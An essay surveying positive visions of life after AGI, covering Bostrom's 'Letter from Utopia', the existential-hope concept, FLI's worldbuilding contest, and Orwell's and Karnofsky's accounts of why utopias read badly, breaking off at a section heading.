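# Positive visions of life after AGI: contests, fiction and philosophy from the existential-risk community

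## What are positive post-AGI visions, and why were they written?

Positive post-AGI visions describe a good future with advanced artificial intelligence. They come as stories, essays, letters, scenarios and worldbuilds (imagined worlds with their own history, institutions and technology). Many of the best-known ones come from people who spend most of their time on how the future could go badly. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the concept of existential risk, wrote a letter from an imagined utopia in 2008. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has spent much of his career warning that AI could kill everyone, wrote a series of essays on what would make a transformed human life worth living. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit known mainly for its campaigns about dangerous technologies, offered up to $100,000 in prizes for hopeful pictures of the year 2045.

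*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey of the genre, uses "post-AGI" for a world in which advanced AI has already reshaped the economy and society at scale. This rules out a lot of ordinary optimism about technology, such as a forecast that chatbots will make tutoring cheaper.

### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every intellectual field. Neither term has an agreed threshold, and some visions leave AGI undefined. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend. An unaligned superintelligence would work towards something nobody wanted, and most good futures in this literature assume that somebody has solved this problem.

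Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a slow takeoff, as defined by a commenter on Future of Life Institute's *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes* (2022), the world economy doubles over eight years (about 9 per cent growth a year) before it ever doubles in two. A fast takeoff is what the philosopher Will MacAskill, in an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, called an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI capabilities with technological upheaval soon after. The speed makes a large difference to any vision because it determines how long parliaments, courts and ordinary people have to adjust.

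An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. This definition goes back to Bostrom, and its second half covers cases that the word "extinction" misses. For example, a totalitarian regime might take over the earth, use mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion, and last for thousands of years until a supervolcano kills everyone. Humanity would have lost most of its potential at the takeover, long before it went extinct.

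### Existential hope

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, consider that regime but give humanity a slight chance of escape. Bostrom's definition requires a permanent loss, so if people do get out, the takeover was never an existential catastrophe, even though everyone should have tried to prevent it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential is not all or nothing, and they use expected value instead, which is the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. They define an existential catastrophe as an event that "causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value".

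An existential catastrophe can be defined as a large fall in expected value. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a large rise an existential eucatastrophe, after J. R. R. Tolkien's term for the sudden good turn at the end of a fairy tale. They define it as an event that "causes there to be much more expected value after the event than before". Existential hope is the chance of such an event, just as existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe.

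Suppose, with invented numbers, that a free humanity has an even chance of a future worth 100 and otherwise gets nothing, so the expected value of its future is 50. The regime takes over and leaves a 2 per cent chance of recovering that earlier position, which lowers the expected value to 1. If the last escape route closes, the value drops to 0, and humanity has suffered a second catastrophe. If people escape, it rises from 1 back to 50, and the escape is a eucatastrophe. The 2 per cent chance is the existential hope of the people living under the regime. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's real historical example of a eucatastrophe is the origin of life, which may have greatly increased the expected value of the planet's future.

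"Hope" here is a probability, not a feeling, so a subject of the regime who has despaired has just as much of it as a cheerful one. "Value" stands for whatever we care about and want in the world, so someone could accept every definition in the report and still have no idea what a good future would contain. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use the concept to argue for steering towards a world that is robustly prepared for whatever comes, which is quite different from writing stories about it. Others have since used the phrase more loosely. The Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, runs a programme called Existential Hope, and in *What if the future could actually be good?* its organisers offer to keep newsletter readers "informed, inspired, and connected".

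### Why people wrote them

People who work to prevent catastrophe often say they spend time on utopian visions because too few others do. *Worldbuilding competition*, the Future of Life Institute's contest page, calls media depictions of the future "overwhelmingly dystopian". FLI explained in the contest announcement why this was a problem for its work. A vivid picture of disaster can make people react to the possibility without considering how probable it is, and they may then turn against the technology altogether. The standard remedy is to pair the warning with a positive message, but FLI found it had few to offer.

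The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives no count of films or novels to support its claim that the media is gloomy. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, writes that the only relevant academic field he could find was utopian studies, which has its roots in literary criticism and seemed to pay more attention to dystopias. When he asked people at the field's annual conference why they had come, a common answer was that it was nearby. This is only an anecdote, but it is consistent with FLI's claim. Karnofsky also thinks the neglect does harm, because people who consider only how badly things could go won't feel how much is at stake. One commenter disagreed that there was a shortage, telling FLI staff that plenty of effort had gone into imagining good futures and that FLI disliked the results, which were either bad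 in familiar ways or good and therefore frightening.

A second reason for writing these visions is to help society decide what to aim for. The research organisation Forethought writes in *Viatopia* (2026) that "We need a north star, but we have none". The essay is named after the goal it proposes, a state of society from which a very good future is likely, whatever that future turns out to be. It argues that many huge problems will arrive at once during the transition to superintelligence, and somebody will have to rank them. For example, a government might have to choose between speeding AI up to cure diseases sooner and slowing it down to spend the time on security and coordination. Fixing the most urgent problem first does not help much, since both look urgent, and it may favour quick wins over the long run. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* adds that avoiding catastrophe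 leaves a vast range of possible futures, including many that fall far short of what humanity could have had.

This seems to show that decision-makers need some way to set priorities, but it does not show that a picture of daily life in 2100 would give them one. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* itself points out that people agree more easily on what counts as disaster than on what counts as flourishing, so describing a desired future could also split a coalition that agrees on what it wants to avoid.

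Another reason for writing positive visions is to motivate people. *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is about how much good AI could do. Amodei describes the risks as the only thing standing between humanity and a fundamentally positive future, and argues that fear can move people but is not enough without hope. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he recalls that he wanted the earlier essay to give people "something inspiring to fight for", and that both enthusiasts for faster AI and advocates of safety seemed to have failed to do so. The claim that people need hope as well as fear is plausible, particularly for those who find constant talk of doom paralysing. But it is a conviction and not a finding, and the head of an AI company also has commercial reasons to want a hopeful public.

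Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, had a more unusual purpose, which was to show that the prospect of a good future might give rivals a reason not to fight. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), he asked how the incentives for conflict would change if humanity had a thousand times as many resources. In a 2024 article of the same name, he works through the case of two actors who share a stock of resources. If the stock is fixed, whatever one gains the other loses.

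Suppose the stock grows a thousandfold, both actors start with half, and each values wealth logarithmically, so that every doubling counts the same. An actor who settles for half of the larger stock ends up with 1,000 times what it had, or about 10 doublings. An actor who grabs 90 per cent ends up with 1,800 times, or about 10.8 doublings, so the grab adds less than one doubling to what was available peacefully. Drexler does not calculate when grabbing stops being worth the risk, but we can if we assume that a failed grab leaves the actor with what it had at the start. With thousandfold growth, grabbing is a bad bet once the chance of failure passes about 8 per cent. If the stock grows by only half, grabbing remains a good bet until the chance of failure reaches about 59 per cent.

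The result of this calculation depends mainly on how much a failed grab would lose. On a logarithmic scale, the advantage of 90 per cent over 50 per cent is the same however large the total is. Drexler acknowledges this in a note, and replies that real people would care far more about doubling their present wealth than about doubling an enormous windfall. That is probably true of most people, but less obviously true of an actor who wants power over others, and Drexler concedes that this desire remains a problem.

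The argument also requires the rivals to understand the prospect in advance. If two governments do not believe in the thousandfold gain, they will go on competing for what exists now. Unlike the other arguments, this one relies on the rivals' belief in the described future to help bring it about.

### Target or mood

A text that serves one of these purposes may not serve the others. One that only cheered readers up would partly address FLI's worry about gloom and Amodei's about motivation. It would not help Forethought's government with its two urgent problems, and it would persuade Drexler's rivals only if they also came to believe in the size of the gain.

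A usable target is a description specific enough to favour some present choices over others and to let someone check later whether the world is approaching it. A mood is the feeling that things could turn out well. Compare two invented sentences:

- "In 2060 people and machines flourish together, and everyone is free to become who they really are."
- "By 2040 every data centre large enough to train a leading AI model has inspectors from at least three rival countries, and any one of them can halt a training run."

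The sentence about flourishing doesn't require anyone to act differently. People who want superintelligence as soon as possible and people who want to ban it can both sign it, and nobody could tell in 2050 whether the world was on course. The sentence about inspectors bears on a decision that a government could face this year. A government about to license a large data centre should make the licence provide for access by foreign inspectors and some means of stopping a run, because both will be harder to add once the building is in use. Someone could also check progress in 2035 by counting the inspectors.

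The inspection scheme may be a terrible idea. The three countries might halt each other's work out of spite or steal each other's secrets. But it is still a usable target, because people can argue about whether it is the right one. A vision can be very detailed without being a usable target. For example, a page about what a woman eats for breakfast on Mars in 2060 gives people no reason to prefer one choice over another today.

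Mood can still matter, because a hopeful story might bring someone into the field who later does something useful there. Finding out whether that has happened would require looking at what readers went on to do, not just at the text.

### The main works, 2008 to 2026

- **2008:** Nick Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia", a short letter from an imagined posthuman future.
- **2009:** Eliezer Yudkowsky's Fun Theory essays, on what a utopia would need to contain to be worth wanting.
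- **2015:** Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report, with its definition of existential hope.
- **2017:** Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, which describes a range of good and bad outcomes after superintelligence.
- **2018:** Drexler's talk on how shared gains could reduce conflict.
- **2021:** Karnofsky's essay on why utopias read badly, and its sequel, *Visualizing Utopia*, on how to picture one.
- **2022:** The Future of Life Institute's worldbuilding contest, which drew 144 teams.
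- **2023:** The Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope Day*, a gathering on what to aim for as well as what to avoid.
- **2023:** Vitalik Buterin's "My techno-optimism", a case for speeding up defensive technologies in particular.
- **2024:** Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*, on what people would do in a world with its practical problems solved.
- **2024:** Rudolf Laine and Florence Hinder's *Positive visions for AI*, an overview with near-future examples.
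- **2024:** Amodei's essay on the benefits of powerful AI.
- **2025:** Richard Ngo's "The Gentle Romance", a story that follows one person from AI assistants to a fully virtual life.
- **2025:** Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, a list of possible actions for improving the future, given survival.
- **2026:** Forethought's essay on viatopia.
- **2026:** *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, which sorts the visions into five rough clusters.

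## What does Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" claim?

Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* (2008) is a short letter from an imaginary future being to any human alive today. The being signs off as "Your Possible Future Self" and writes on behalf of all its contemporaries. Some of them are what living people could become, and others are what unborn children could become or artificial persons not yet made. They will exist only if people today bring them about. In the earliest version, from December 2005, the narrator compares the letter to an invitation to a ball that goes ahead only if the guests turn up.

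Bostrom published the letter in the journal *Studies in Ethics, Law, and Technology* in April 2008 and was still revising it in 2020. He does not mention superintelligent machines in it. Most of the changes he wants are to human beings, and they come from transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond present human limits. In an academic essay on transhumanist values, he lists much the same aims, including a far longer healthy life, an end to unnecessary suffering, and greater intellectual and emotional capacities.

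### Why he wrote it as a letter

Bostrom connected the letter with AI in an interview with Andy Fitch, also titled *Letter from Utopia*, which was mostly about his book on the dangers of superintelligence. He said the future could be so good that every precaution against losing it is worthwhile, and called it a "huge prize that is ours to lose". He sometimes found this hard to get across, and the letter was one of his attempts to do so. He said that if more people shared some sense of the prize, it might motivate the hard work and patience that reaching it will take.

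The letter may also have a personal source. Khatchadourian (2015) describes in his *New Yorker* profile, *The Doomsday Invention*, how the teenage Bostrom read Nietzsche and Schopenhauer in a forest clearing and had a euphoric insight into what he could learn and achieve. Bostrom told him the experience was hard to convey in words and sent him a photograph of a painting instead. The letter's narrator has the same trouble and keeps apologising for it.

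The letter form lets Bostrom present a good future as the report of someone who lives there, but it adds no evidence because he invented the witness. The academic Andy Miah made fun of this in *Letter to Utopia* (2008), a reply in the same issue of the journal. An earlier draft, *Letter to Utopia, v1.0* (2007), ends with a postscript about a second letter, apparently from the utopians' successors, who warn that it has all gone wrong and that humans should ignore the first letter. Since both witnesses are invented, readers have no basis for believing one over the other. Any support for Bostrom's claims has to come from the reader's own memory, which is where his narrator starts.

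### The three transformations

The narrator tells humans to find the means to make three changes in themselves. The first is to secure life, because seventy years is too short for what the narrator calls the maturity of the soul. People should tackle infection, violence, malnutrition, heart failure and cancer, but put the most effort into ageing itself. In time they should move their minds onto something more durable than a brain, with being frozen in liquid nitrogen as a backup until then. The narrator thinks that if your life is good, any death is premature before the heat death of the universe, when no usable energy remains.

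Expanding cognition means raising intelligence and adding new faculties. The narrator asks the reader to imagine a world without music, then to wonder what other harmonies might exist that no human can hear. Greater intelligence is partly a means to Utopia, since people without insight would lose their way, and also part of the goal, because Utopia would exist in conscious experience.

Elevating well-being is mainly about pleasure. The narrator wants to remove the worst suffering and open up enjoyments that nobody has had yet. Bostrom is most cautious here. Emotions have functions (in the 2005 version he includes hate, contempt, jealousy and sadness), so people who remove them carelessly could end up worse off. He advises humans to go slowly until they have the wisdom to do it properly. Miah asks how they would know they had reached that point, and Bostrom offers no test.

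A 2007 post on the blog In the Medieval Middle described the letter's ideal as a life of only the more euphoric emotions, "all mind and no body". This is a little unfair, given the letter's warning about emotions. In later versions, the narrator also says that utopians may or may not have bodies of flesh.

### The argument from peak experience

Without its imagery, Bostrom's argument goes roughly like this:

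1. Most people have had a few moments that were far better than the rest of their lives.
2. They soon forget how good those moments were, so they underestimate how good life can be.
3. Each of those moments happened in a physical brain, so states at least that good are possible.
4. Human brains can enter only a small part of the range of possible mental states.
5. No law of nature stops people from building minds that can reach the rest.
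6. The best possible lives may therefore be far better than anything anyone has known.

People do forget how good a wonderful moment was, which Bostrom compares to soot settling on everything within the hour. But they also sometimes remember a holiday as much better than it seemed at the time. The sense that a wonderful moment is "more real" than ordinary life could just be part of how the moment feels, and not a guide to its value. Miah does not recognise his own life in Bostrom's description. He can't pick out a best experience, and he says that very banal moments have taught him things.

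The claim that such states are possible is the strongest part of the argument, since people have already experienced them. In a 2010 version of the letter, reprinted in *"Letter from Utopia" and Other Triple-S Transhumanist Media*, the narrator tells readers that they hold the "fading proof" of a higher life in their old photographs. But this shows only that a human can feel at least this good for perhaps an hour, in the middle of a life with many other things in it.

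In *Actually possible* (2021), an essay on his blog Hands and Cities, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith adds some biology to the letter's discussion of states that human brains can't enter. A human brain has some 100 billion neurons, runs on about 20 watts and sends signals at a few hundred metres per second at most. None of these figures is near a physical limit. Small changes in brain chemistry already dramatically change how life feels, and the changes in brain structure and cell count that separate ants from mice and monkeys from humans are small compared with what is possible.

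This gives good reason to think that very different minds are possible, but not that we would value their lives more. Carlsmith thinks this is where the argument is most likely to fail. Perhaps "our values are small", and humans cannot value anything much deeper or more intense than what they have now. For example, a woman might love playing chess with her brother. A mind a million times larger could play games she can't conceive of, but those games might contain no more of what she liked about the chess.

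If experience can get much better than the best hour of a human life, it can probably also get much worse than the worst hour. People who learn to build new kinds of mind could build ones that suffer more than anything in history has, so anyone who accepts Bostrom's argument should also be more worried about what gets built. His narrator remarks that we forget how bad life can be as well as how good, but draws only the hopeful conclusion.

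The argument also barely indicates how much better life could be. In the 2005 and 2010 versions, the narrator supposes that the reader's highest peak is eight kilometres up and puts Utopia a million light years beyond that. Nothing in the argument supports this ratio of about a billion billion. The narrator of the 2005 version calls the reader's best moment a landmark that shows a direction, which seems about right. By 2020 Bostrom had dropped the light years but kept the narrator's assurance that its own existence breaks no law of nature. This is probably true of a mind somewhat happier and cleverer than ours, but for a being like the narrator, the letter offers no evidence except the narrator's word.

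### Can a peak last?

A brain that can reach a wonderful state for an hour may not be able to stay there, or staying may spoil the state. Bostrom's narrator admits that people are usually relieved when normal life returns. That is true of present brains, but a redesign might change it. In the 2005 version, the narrator also guesses that the reader doubts whether anyone could function in lasting bliss.

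The doubt is reasonable, because pleasure and pain guide what we do. A woman who felt perfect bliss with her hand on a hot stove would have little reason to move it. One possible solution is to raise the whole range of feeling instead of fixing it at the top, so that the burn feels mildly pleasant and taking the hand away feels much better. People with a sunny temperament already feel better than others most of the time and still avoid hot stoves, but nobody knows how far the range could be raised before feelings stopped guiding us.

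Some peaks pose a harder problem because they depend on something outside the person's head. Bostrom's list of blissful moments includes a triumph with true friends. Engineers might one day reproduce the feeling of triumph every second, but the person who had it would have won nothing and might have no friends. Miah makes a related point about love. He can't separate the bliss he and his partner have shared from the hardship they have been through together. He doesn't think all hardship is like this. He would happily do without kidney stones, but he would keep the hardship of raising a child.

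Whether peaks can multiply without losing their value therefore depends on what makes them valuable. In the commentary that follows the 2010 text, a co-founder of the Qualia Research Institute, which studies consciousness, holds that value lies in how an experience feels. The writer calls it a "severe delusion" to locate value in what the experience is about, and attributes that delusion to Yudkowsky's Fun Theory. If the commentary is correct, copying the feeling is enough, but if Miah is closer to the truth, each new peak has to come from a real achievement or relationship. A long life could still contain many of those, but no drug or implant would supply them.

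Bostrom seems to want utopia to offer both pleasure and new things to understand and do. His narrator says the utopians sprinkle pleasure in their tea, but also insists that their life is more than a greater quantity of what humans have, with ideas and games that no human mind could hold. The letter is more convincing about the ideas and games, because they would give the utopians something to take pleasure in.

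### Concrete and sublime utopias

Carlsmith divides visions of utopia into concrete and sublime. A concrete utopia is specific and usually on a human scale, such as a heaven where angels sing and you see your family again. One of his friends hopes to sit on a giant pile of pizza and play video games all day, which is also concrete. A sublime utopia is one whose author stresses that we can't comprehend it. An example is heaven as eternal union with God.

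Many critics find concrete utopias unappealing. Carlsmith objects that they are too small, because they tend to be the present world with its problems removed and somebody's favourite style added. He borrows a comparison from Bostrom, who imagined great apes debating whether to evolve into humans and listing plentiful bananas as an advantage. The apes would be right that humans can have a lot of bananas, but this would tell them almost nothing about human life. Carlsmith still thinks concrete pictures help people to feel that a better world is possible and to compare political arrangements. His objection applies to futures in which people change themselves, and he grants that the pictures would be more accurate if human bodies and brains stayed as they are.

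Sublime utopias avoid the banana mistake but can end up with no content at all. Carlsmith considers Bostrom's letter the best sublime utopia he has come across, because it starts from moments that readers remember and extrapolates from them. He is inclined to think, though he doesn't claim to have shown, that the result would be strange but recognisable, so that someone who really understood Utopia would find in it what first moved them in love or beauty. The argument depends on this, because humans would have little reason to work towards a state in which they could recognise nothing they care about.

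The title of his essay refers to the fact that he insists all this is physically possible, as laptops were before anyone invented them. His argument assumes only that a peak experience is a physical change in a direction people care about, and that physical systems could go much further in that direction. It doesn't require that peak experiences reveal hidden truths or that the technology is close. This answers people who dismiss the idea as a "rapture of the nerds". It also answers the worry that such moments only seem more real, because he never relies on their seeming so. He adds that a utopia made of atoms, unlike heaven, would have frictions, conflicts and limits.

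But the laptop comparison makes things look easier than they are, because physics permits much that nobody will ever build. Carlsmith says the path is open "if we don't mess up", a condition that covers everything governments, companies and ordinary people might get wrong on the way.

Bostrom wants people today to protect the possibility of utopia and leave the details of its design to a wiser and safer species. Past attempts to build utopia produced failed communes and badly planned cities, and the worst ended in purges of whoever stood in the way.

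### What the letter leaves out

Bostrom's narrator refuses to give a blueprint, timetable or roadmap, and says Utopia is neither a location nor a form of social organisation. In 2005 the narrator said that democratisation alone would not bring it about. By 2020 Bostrom had added that acts of parliament wouldn't either, and his narrator declines to give political advice while granting that politics may be decisive. The narrator gives society only one line, in a list of short definitions near the end, calling it a tapestry whose weavers are equal to its threads. Bostrom doesn't specify who makes the laws, or what happens to people who would rather stay as they are. Miah asked who had nominated the writer to speak for everyone, and whether peace had required great conflicts or the suppression of some ways of life. In the review *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bayesian Investor points out that Bostrom's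 later book of the same name keeps the emphasis on technology.

Bostrom had reasons for leaving out a detailed plan. His narrator fears that the pursuit of Utopia will bring out the worst in people, and a plan would give them something to impose on each other. But without one, readers can do less with the letter. The call to secure life comes closest to a usable target, since following it would mean funding research into ageing ahead of many other things, and death rates could be used to measure progress. Little else in the letter is as definite. Daniel Speyer's excerpt for Secular Solstice, a non-religious winter gathering, begins with the moment of bliss and the soot that covers it.

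Bostrom's narrator gives humans reasons both to hurry and to be cautious. One of the closing definitions describes guilt as the utopians' knowledge that they could have created Utopia sooner. The narrator also tells humans to approach with care and to swerve if they smell their wings singeing. Forethought's imaginary government, which has to choose between faster cures and more time for security, could cite the letter in support of either choice.

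Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on who the reader is. If a good future would last a billion years, humanity would lose only one hundred-millionth of it by waiting ten years, so waiting is worthwhile for even a tiny reduction in the risk of losing everything. This fits what Bostrom told Fitch about taking every precaution. But a woman of eighty who accepts the invitation to become the narrator will probably miss that future entirely if it arrives ten years late. Bostrom addresses the letter to both her and humanity, and he does not say how to weigh her interests against humanity's.

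## Why do descriptions of utopia so often read badly?

Bostrom's narrator never describes an ordinary day in Utopia. Writers who describe one usually end up with a place few readers want to live in. George Orwell tried to explain why in "Can Socialists Be Happy?" (1943), a Christmas essay he wrote for the left-wing weekly *Tribune* under the name John Freeman.

### Happiness as relief

Orwell thought Dickens was almost the only modern writer who could describe happiness convincingly. The Cratchits in *A Christmas Carol* are a poor family with a sick son, and they enjoy their Christmas dinner because for once they have enough to eat. Orwell argued that readers believe in their happiness because it is incomplete and comes only once a year.

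Orwell thought that all descriptions of permanent happiness had failed. In H. G. Wells's novels of the early 1920s, war, poverty, dirt, disease and overwork have vanished. Orwell granted that everyone wants to be rid of these things, but asked whether anyone wants to live in the world that remains. He found descriptions of heaven just as disappointing. Preachers could terrify a congregation by describing hell, but for heaven they fell back on words like "ecstasy" and "bliss".

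Orwell argued that people can describe happiness, and perhaps imagine it, only by contrast with something worse. What they put in heaven depends on what they lack, so overworked and poor people pictured endless rest and streets of gold. He compared inventors of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks that happiness consists in not having toothache. He thought medieval songs about spring were so cheerful because spring brought green vegetables, milk and fresh meat after months of salt pork in a smoky hut. A writer who makes happiness permanent removes this contrast, and readers stop believing in the happiness.

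Orwell's argument works well for a feast, but people also enjoy things, such as music, that don't relieve any earlier discomfort. Readers can also supply the contrast themselves. Someone who has watched a parent die of cancer might be moved by a story set in a world without it, even if the characters have never heard of the disease. Orwell's argument is better evidence about how hard permanent happiness is to describe than about how good it would be to have.

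He concluded that the real objective of socialism was human brotherhood, not happiness, though happiness might come as a by-product. He also thought people could work towards something they saw only dimly. Thousands of men would bleed to death in the Russian snow that Christmas, and he thought making such deaths impossible was a good objective even though nobody could describe a peaceful world in detail. This is a more usable goal than most utopias, because anyone can check whether soldiers are still dying.

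### Dull, homogeneous and alien

Karnofsky gives three reasons why utopias sound unattractive. The first, and the only one close to Orwell's, is that they sound dull because the writer has removed conflict. People get satisfaction from overcoming difficulties, friends bond over shared trouble, and a lot of humour is at somebody's expense. Karnofsky's example is *Walden Two*, a 1948 novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner about a planned community. Its members work about four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on things like music, chess and tennis. Each detail sounds like an improvement on most people's lives, but Karnofsky pictures fake smiles and half-hearted games of tennis. Ryan, who described his ideal world for Scientific American's *What's Your Utopia?*, wanted to keep competition and disagreement for much the same reason.

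Utopias sound homogeneous because a writer describing daily life has to choose a particular way of living, which will suit only a small part of the population. In Walden Two, the community raises children collectively and frowns on personal thanks. A reader who imagines these customs applying to everyone starts to wonder who enforces them. Suppose, for illustration, that each detail puts off one reader in ten, independently of the others. After ten details, only about 35 per cent of readers would have found nothing to dislike.

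Descriptions of utopia sound alien because people value many things about their present lives that they could not list, so an imagined world always seems to lack something. Karnofsky thinks the present could easily sound like a horrible dystopia to most people from a thousand years ago, even though it is probably much better than their world. A medieval villager might hear that many of us live among strangers, rarely pray and pay other people to look after our parents, and conclude that something had gone terribly wrong. Yudkowsky goes further and argues that a really good future would scare us.

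Karnofsky uses the same three reasons to explain Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Its people have peace, great wealth and advanced technology, which ought to produce a utopia. He suspects that anyone who described such a world in detail would make readers uneasy without trying. Huxley adds to the unease by having the state raise every child and making the characters horrified by any strong emotion.

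If Karnofsky is right, a good world can sound bad, but the worlds in these books may also sound bad because they are bad. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill says that philosophers' utopias quickly look dystopian because nobody yet knows what an ideal future looks like. Karnofsky's *Utopia links* quotes at length a less flattering explanation from the blog Overcoming Bias. It claims that people praise peace and fraternity because it makes them look good, but really crave fights they expect to win at others' expense, and a utopia offers few of those.

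Karnofsky was also reacting to Wikipedia's summary of *Walden Two*, and few novels are appealing in summary. Some readers liked Skinner's community enough to copy it, and in 1967 a group of them founded Twin Oaks, a commune in Virginia that has lasted for decades but stayed small. Its longevity and small size fit the idea that a specific way of life can appeal strongly to a few people and not at all to most.

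### What the survey found

Karnofsky collected utopias from existing writings, added some of his own, and had several hundred people, recruited online through Positly, rate the most appealing ones. All averaged below 4 out of 5. In the top-scoring description, people can do whatever they want as long as they don't interfere with anyone else's life. They can buy and sell anything, and they choose their own daily activities and their children's education. Technology has made everything affordable, and everyone feels "happy, wealthy, and fulfilled". A version that left out the happiness, wealth and fulfilment came third. These results surprised Karnofsky because his respondents were overwhelmingly on the political left. A utopia he had written around government did very badly.

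Individual features of a utopia scored much higher than descriptions of whole worlds. Karnofsky reports that "no one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and "there is no discrimination by race or gender" all scored 4.5 or higher. Orwell had noticed the same thing about Wells's utopias, whose readers wanted every feature but did not want to live there.

A utopia that everyone finds middling and one that half the respondents love and half hate would both average 3, so every respondent could have seen a world they loved without any world averaging 4. The winning description also says that everyone is fulfilled, and some people may have rated it highly because of that and not because of the freedom to sell anything. But the version without that line came third, which suggests that the freedom also appealed to people. It would help to know how a paragraph about present-day life would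 score. If it also scored below 4, we would learn more from the survey about how people react to descriptions of societies than about utopias.

The gap between properties and whole worlds is harder to explain away, since both came from the same survey. But it may exist only because a longer description contains more to object to.

### Freedom or detail

The winning utopia resembles the one in Robert Nozick's 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, where people who dislike their community can leave and start their own. Karnofsky sees a trade-off in how much detail to include. If a writer promises only freedom of choice, readers can imagine keeping whatever they like about their present lives, but they have nothing specific to picture. Details make the utopia easier to picture but also give readers something to dislike.

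For somebody who wants a target, this trade-off is less severe than it looks, because a rule can be precise without specifying how people spend their days. An invented example is "Any adult may leave any community and take a fixed share of its wealth." A legislature could pass or reject that rule, and people could check later whether it was working. It would still raise hard questions, such as what to do about a ten-year-old who hates the community her parents chose.

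### One Tuesday in three utopias

In his follow-up essay, Karnofsky gives up on finding one description that satisfies everybody. Instead, he lays out a spectrum of worlds and hopes each reader will like some point on it. At one end is the present world with a few clearly bad things removed, and at the other is a world that keeps nothing of the present. An invented nurse called Ines makes the differences easier to see.

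In a conservative utopia, everything is as it is now except that nobody gets cancer. Ines, for example, works on an orthopaedic ward because her hospital no longer has an oncology ward. Her back hurts, a patient's son shouts at her, and she is behind with the rent. In the evening she has dinner with her mother, who in our world would have died of cancer at fifty. Karnofsky also suggests removing other problems, such as hunger and racism. The result is clearly better than the present, but it isn't paradise.

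Further along, everyone is healthy and has a comfortable income without having to work. Many people spend their time on art, games and science far more ambitious than ours. Ines no longer works as a nurse, because there are no patients. On Tuesday morning she works on a "sandwich", an artwork in which the audience lives through years of somebody else's life so that a meal arrives at exactly the right moment. The critics hated her last one, and she is jealous of a friend whose sandwich is enormously popular. After lunch she plays basketball in a virtual arena with the abilities of a professional.

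Karnofsky keeps the jealousy, failure and inequality to preserve most of what readers might miss about the present. In a slightly more radical version, meditation and similar practices have made nearly everyone calmer, and the bad reviews barely bother Ines. He admits that this world already sounds a little duller and stranger.

At the radical end of Karnofsky's spectrum, everyone feels as much pleasure as possible all the time. Ines is blissfully happy from morning to night, and there is nothing else to say about her day. Karnofsky includes this world for completeness and does not expect readers to like it.

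Karnofsky expects the objection that Ines, in the middle world, has lost a job that helped sick people. He replies that most people today don't save lives at work, and that those who do don't seem noticeably happier or more fulfilled. He gives no data, and his reply answers only part of the objection. Ines may have liked nursing because her patients needed her, and she could miss that even if she had been no happier as a nurse. Bostrom later wrote most of a book about this problem.

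Karnofsky's favourite is a waiting room with a door to each of four worlds. Citizens choose a door, can come back later to try another, and can design new worlds of their own. This gives people freedom and something to picture, but it makes every choice an individual one. If Ines's husband walks through the door to constant bliss, she can follow him or lose him. People may also choose to forget the waiting room for, say, ten years, and someone who is miserable after a month can't change their mind.

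Karnofsky hopes the world will keep improving in small steps, so that people can get used to each change or refuse it. He doesn't expect anyone to choose a whole utopia at once. Much of modern life would horrify someone from 300 years ago, but a person who had lived through all 300 years might feel fine about it. He therefore thinks it is reasonable to resist a world that one hasn't approached gradually. His hope for gradual change is in tension with his belief that the long-run future could come surprisingly quickly, because in a fast takeoff people might have to get used to 300 years of change in a few years.

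### A good story, a good home or a good forecast

A description of utopia can fail as a story, as a place to live or as a forecast, and it can fail in one of these ways while succeeding in another. The Cratchits' Christmas is a good story about a life that nobody would choose. A life can also be pleasant to live and dull to read about, as most people's best holidays would be if they were made into novels. The world without cancer is easy to want but hard to believe in, because a civilisation that could prevent every cancer would surely have changed much else. Ines's first Tuesday is the most reassuring of the three descriptions and probably the worst forecast.

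The complaint that utopias are dull applies mostly to stories, and writers have found ways round it. Karnofsky recommends television programmes about sport, performing or baking, such as *Ted Lasso* and *The Great British Baking Show*, to people who want a feel for his middle world. Viewers care how a cake turns out even though nobody will go hungry if it fails.

Iain M. Banks's Culture novels do this on a much larger scale. The Culture is an interstellar civilisation with no money and almost no illness, where superintelligent machines called Minds do most of the governing. Karnofsky counts the novels among the most successful utopian visions, but points out that most of the action happens where the Culture meets hostile civilisations. In *The Player of Games* (1988), for example, a champion board-game player travels to a cruel empire that chooses its ruler through a game. But the plot begins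 inside the Culture, where pride is enough to get him into trouble even though everyone has everything they need. He is bored and wants a perfect win that nobody has managed before, and he cheats to get it, which exposes him to blackmail.

Many readers would also like to live in the Culture. It is much weaker as a forecast, because the novels hardly explain how anyone built machines that are so powerful and treat people so well.

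In *The Dispossessed* (1974), Ursula K. Le Guin set her anarchist utopia on a dry moon, where people have no government, police or private property and share what little they have through a long drought. They also put heavy pressure on one another to conform. The hero, a physicist, discovers that a jealous colleague controls what he can publish, although officially nobody has power over anyone else. The novel is neither dull nor homogeneous, and many readers admire the society, though fewer would probably move there.

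### Utopias with faults

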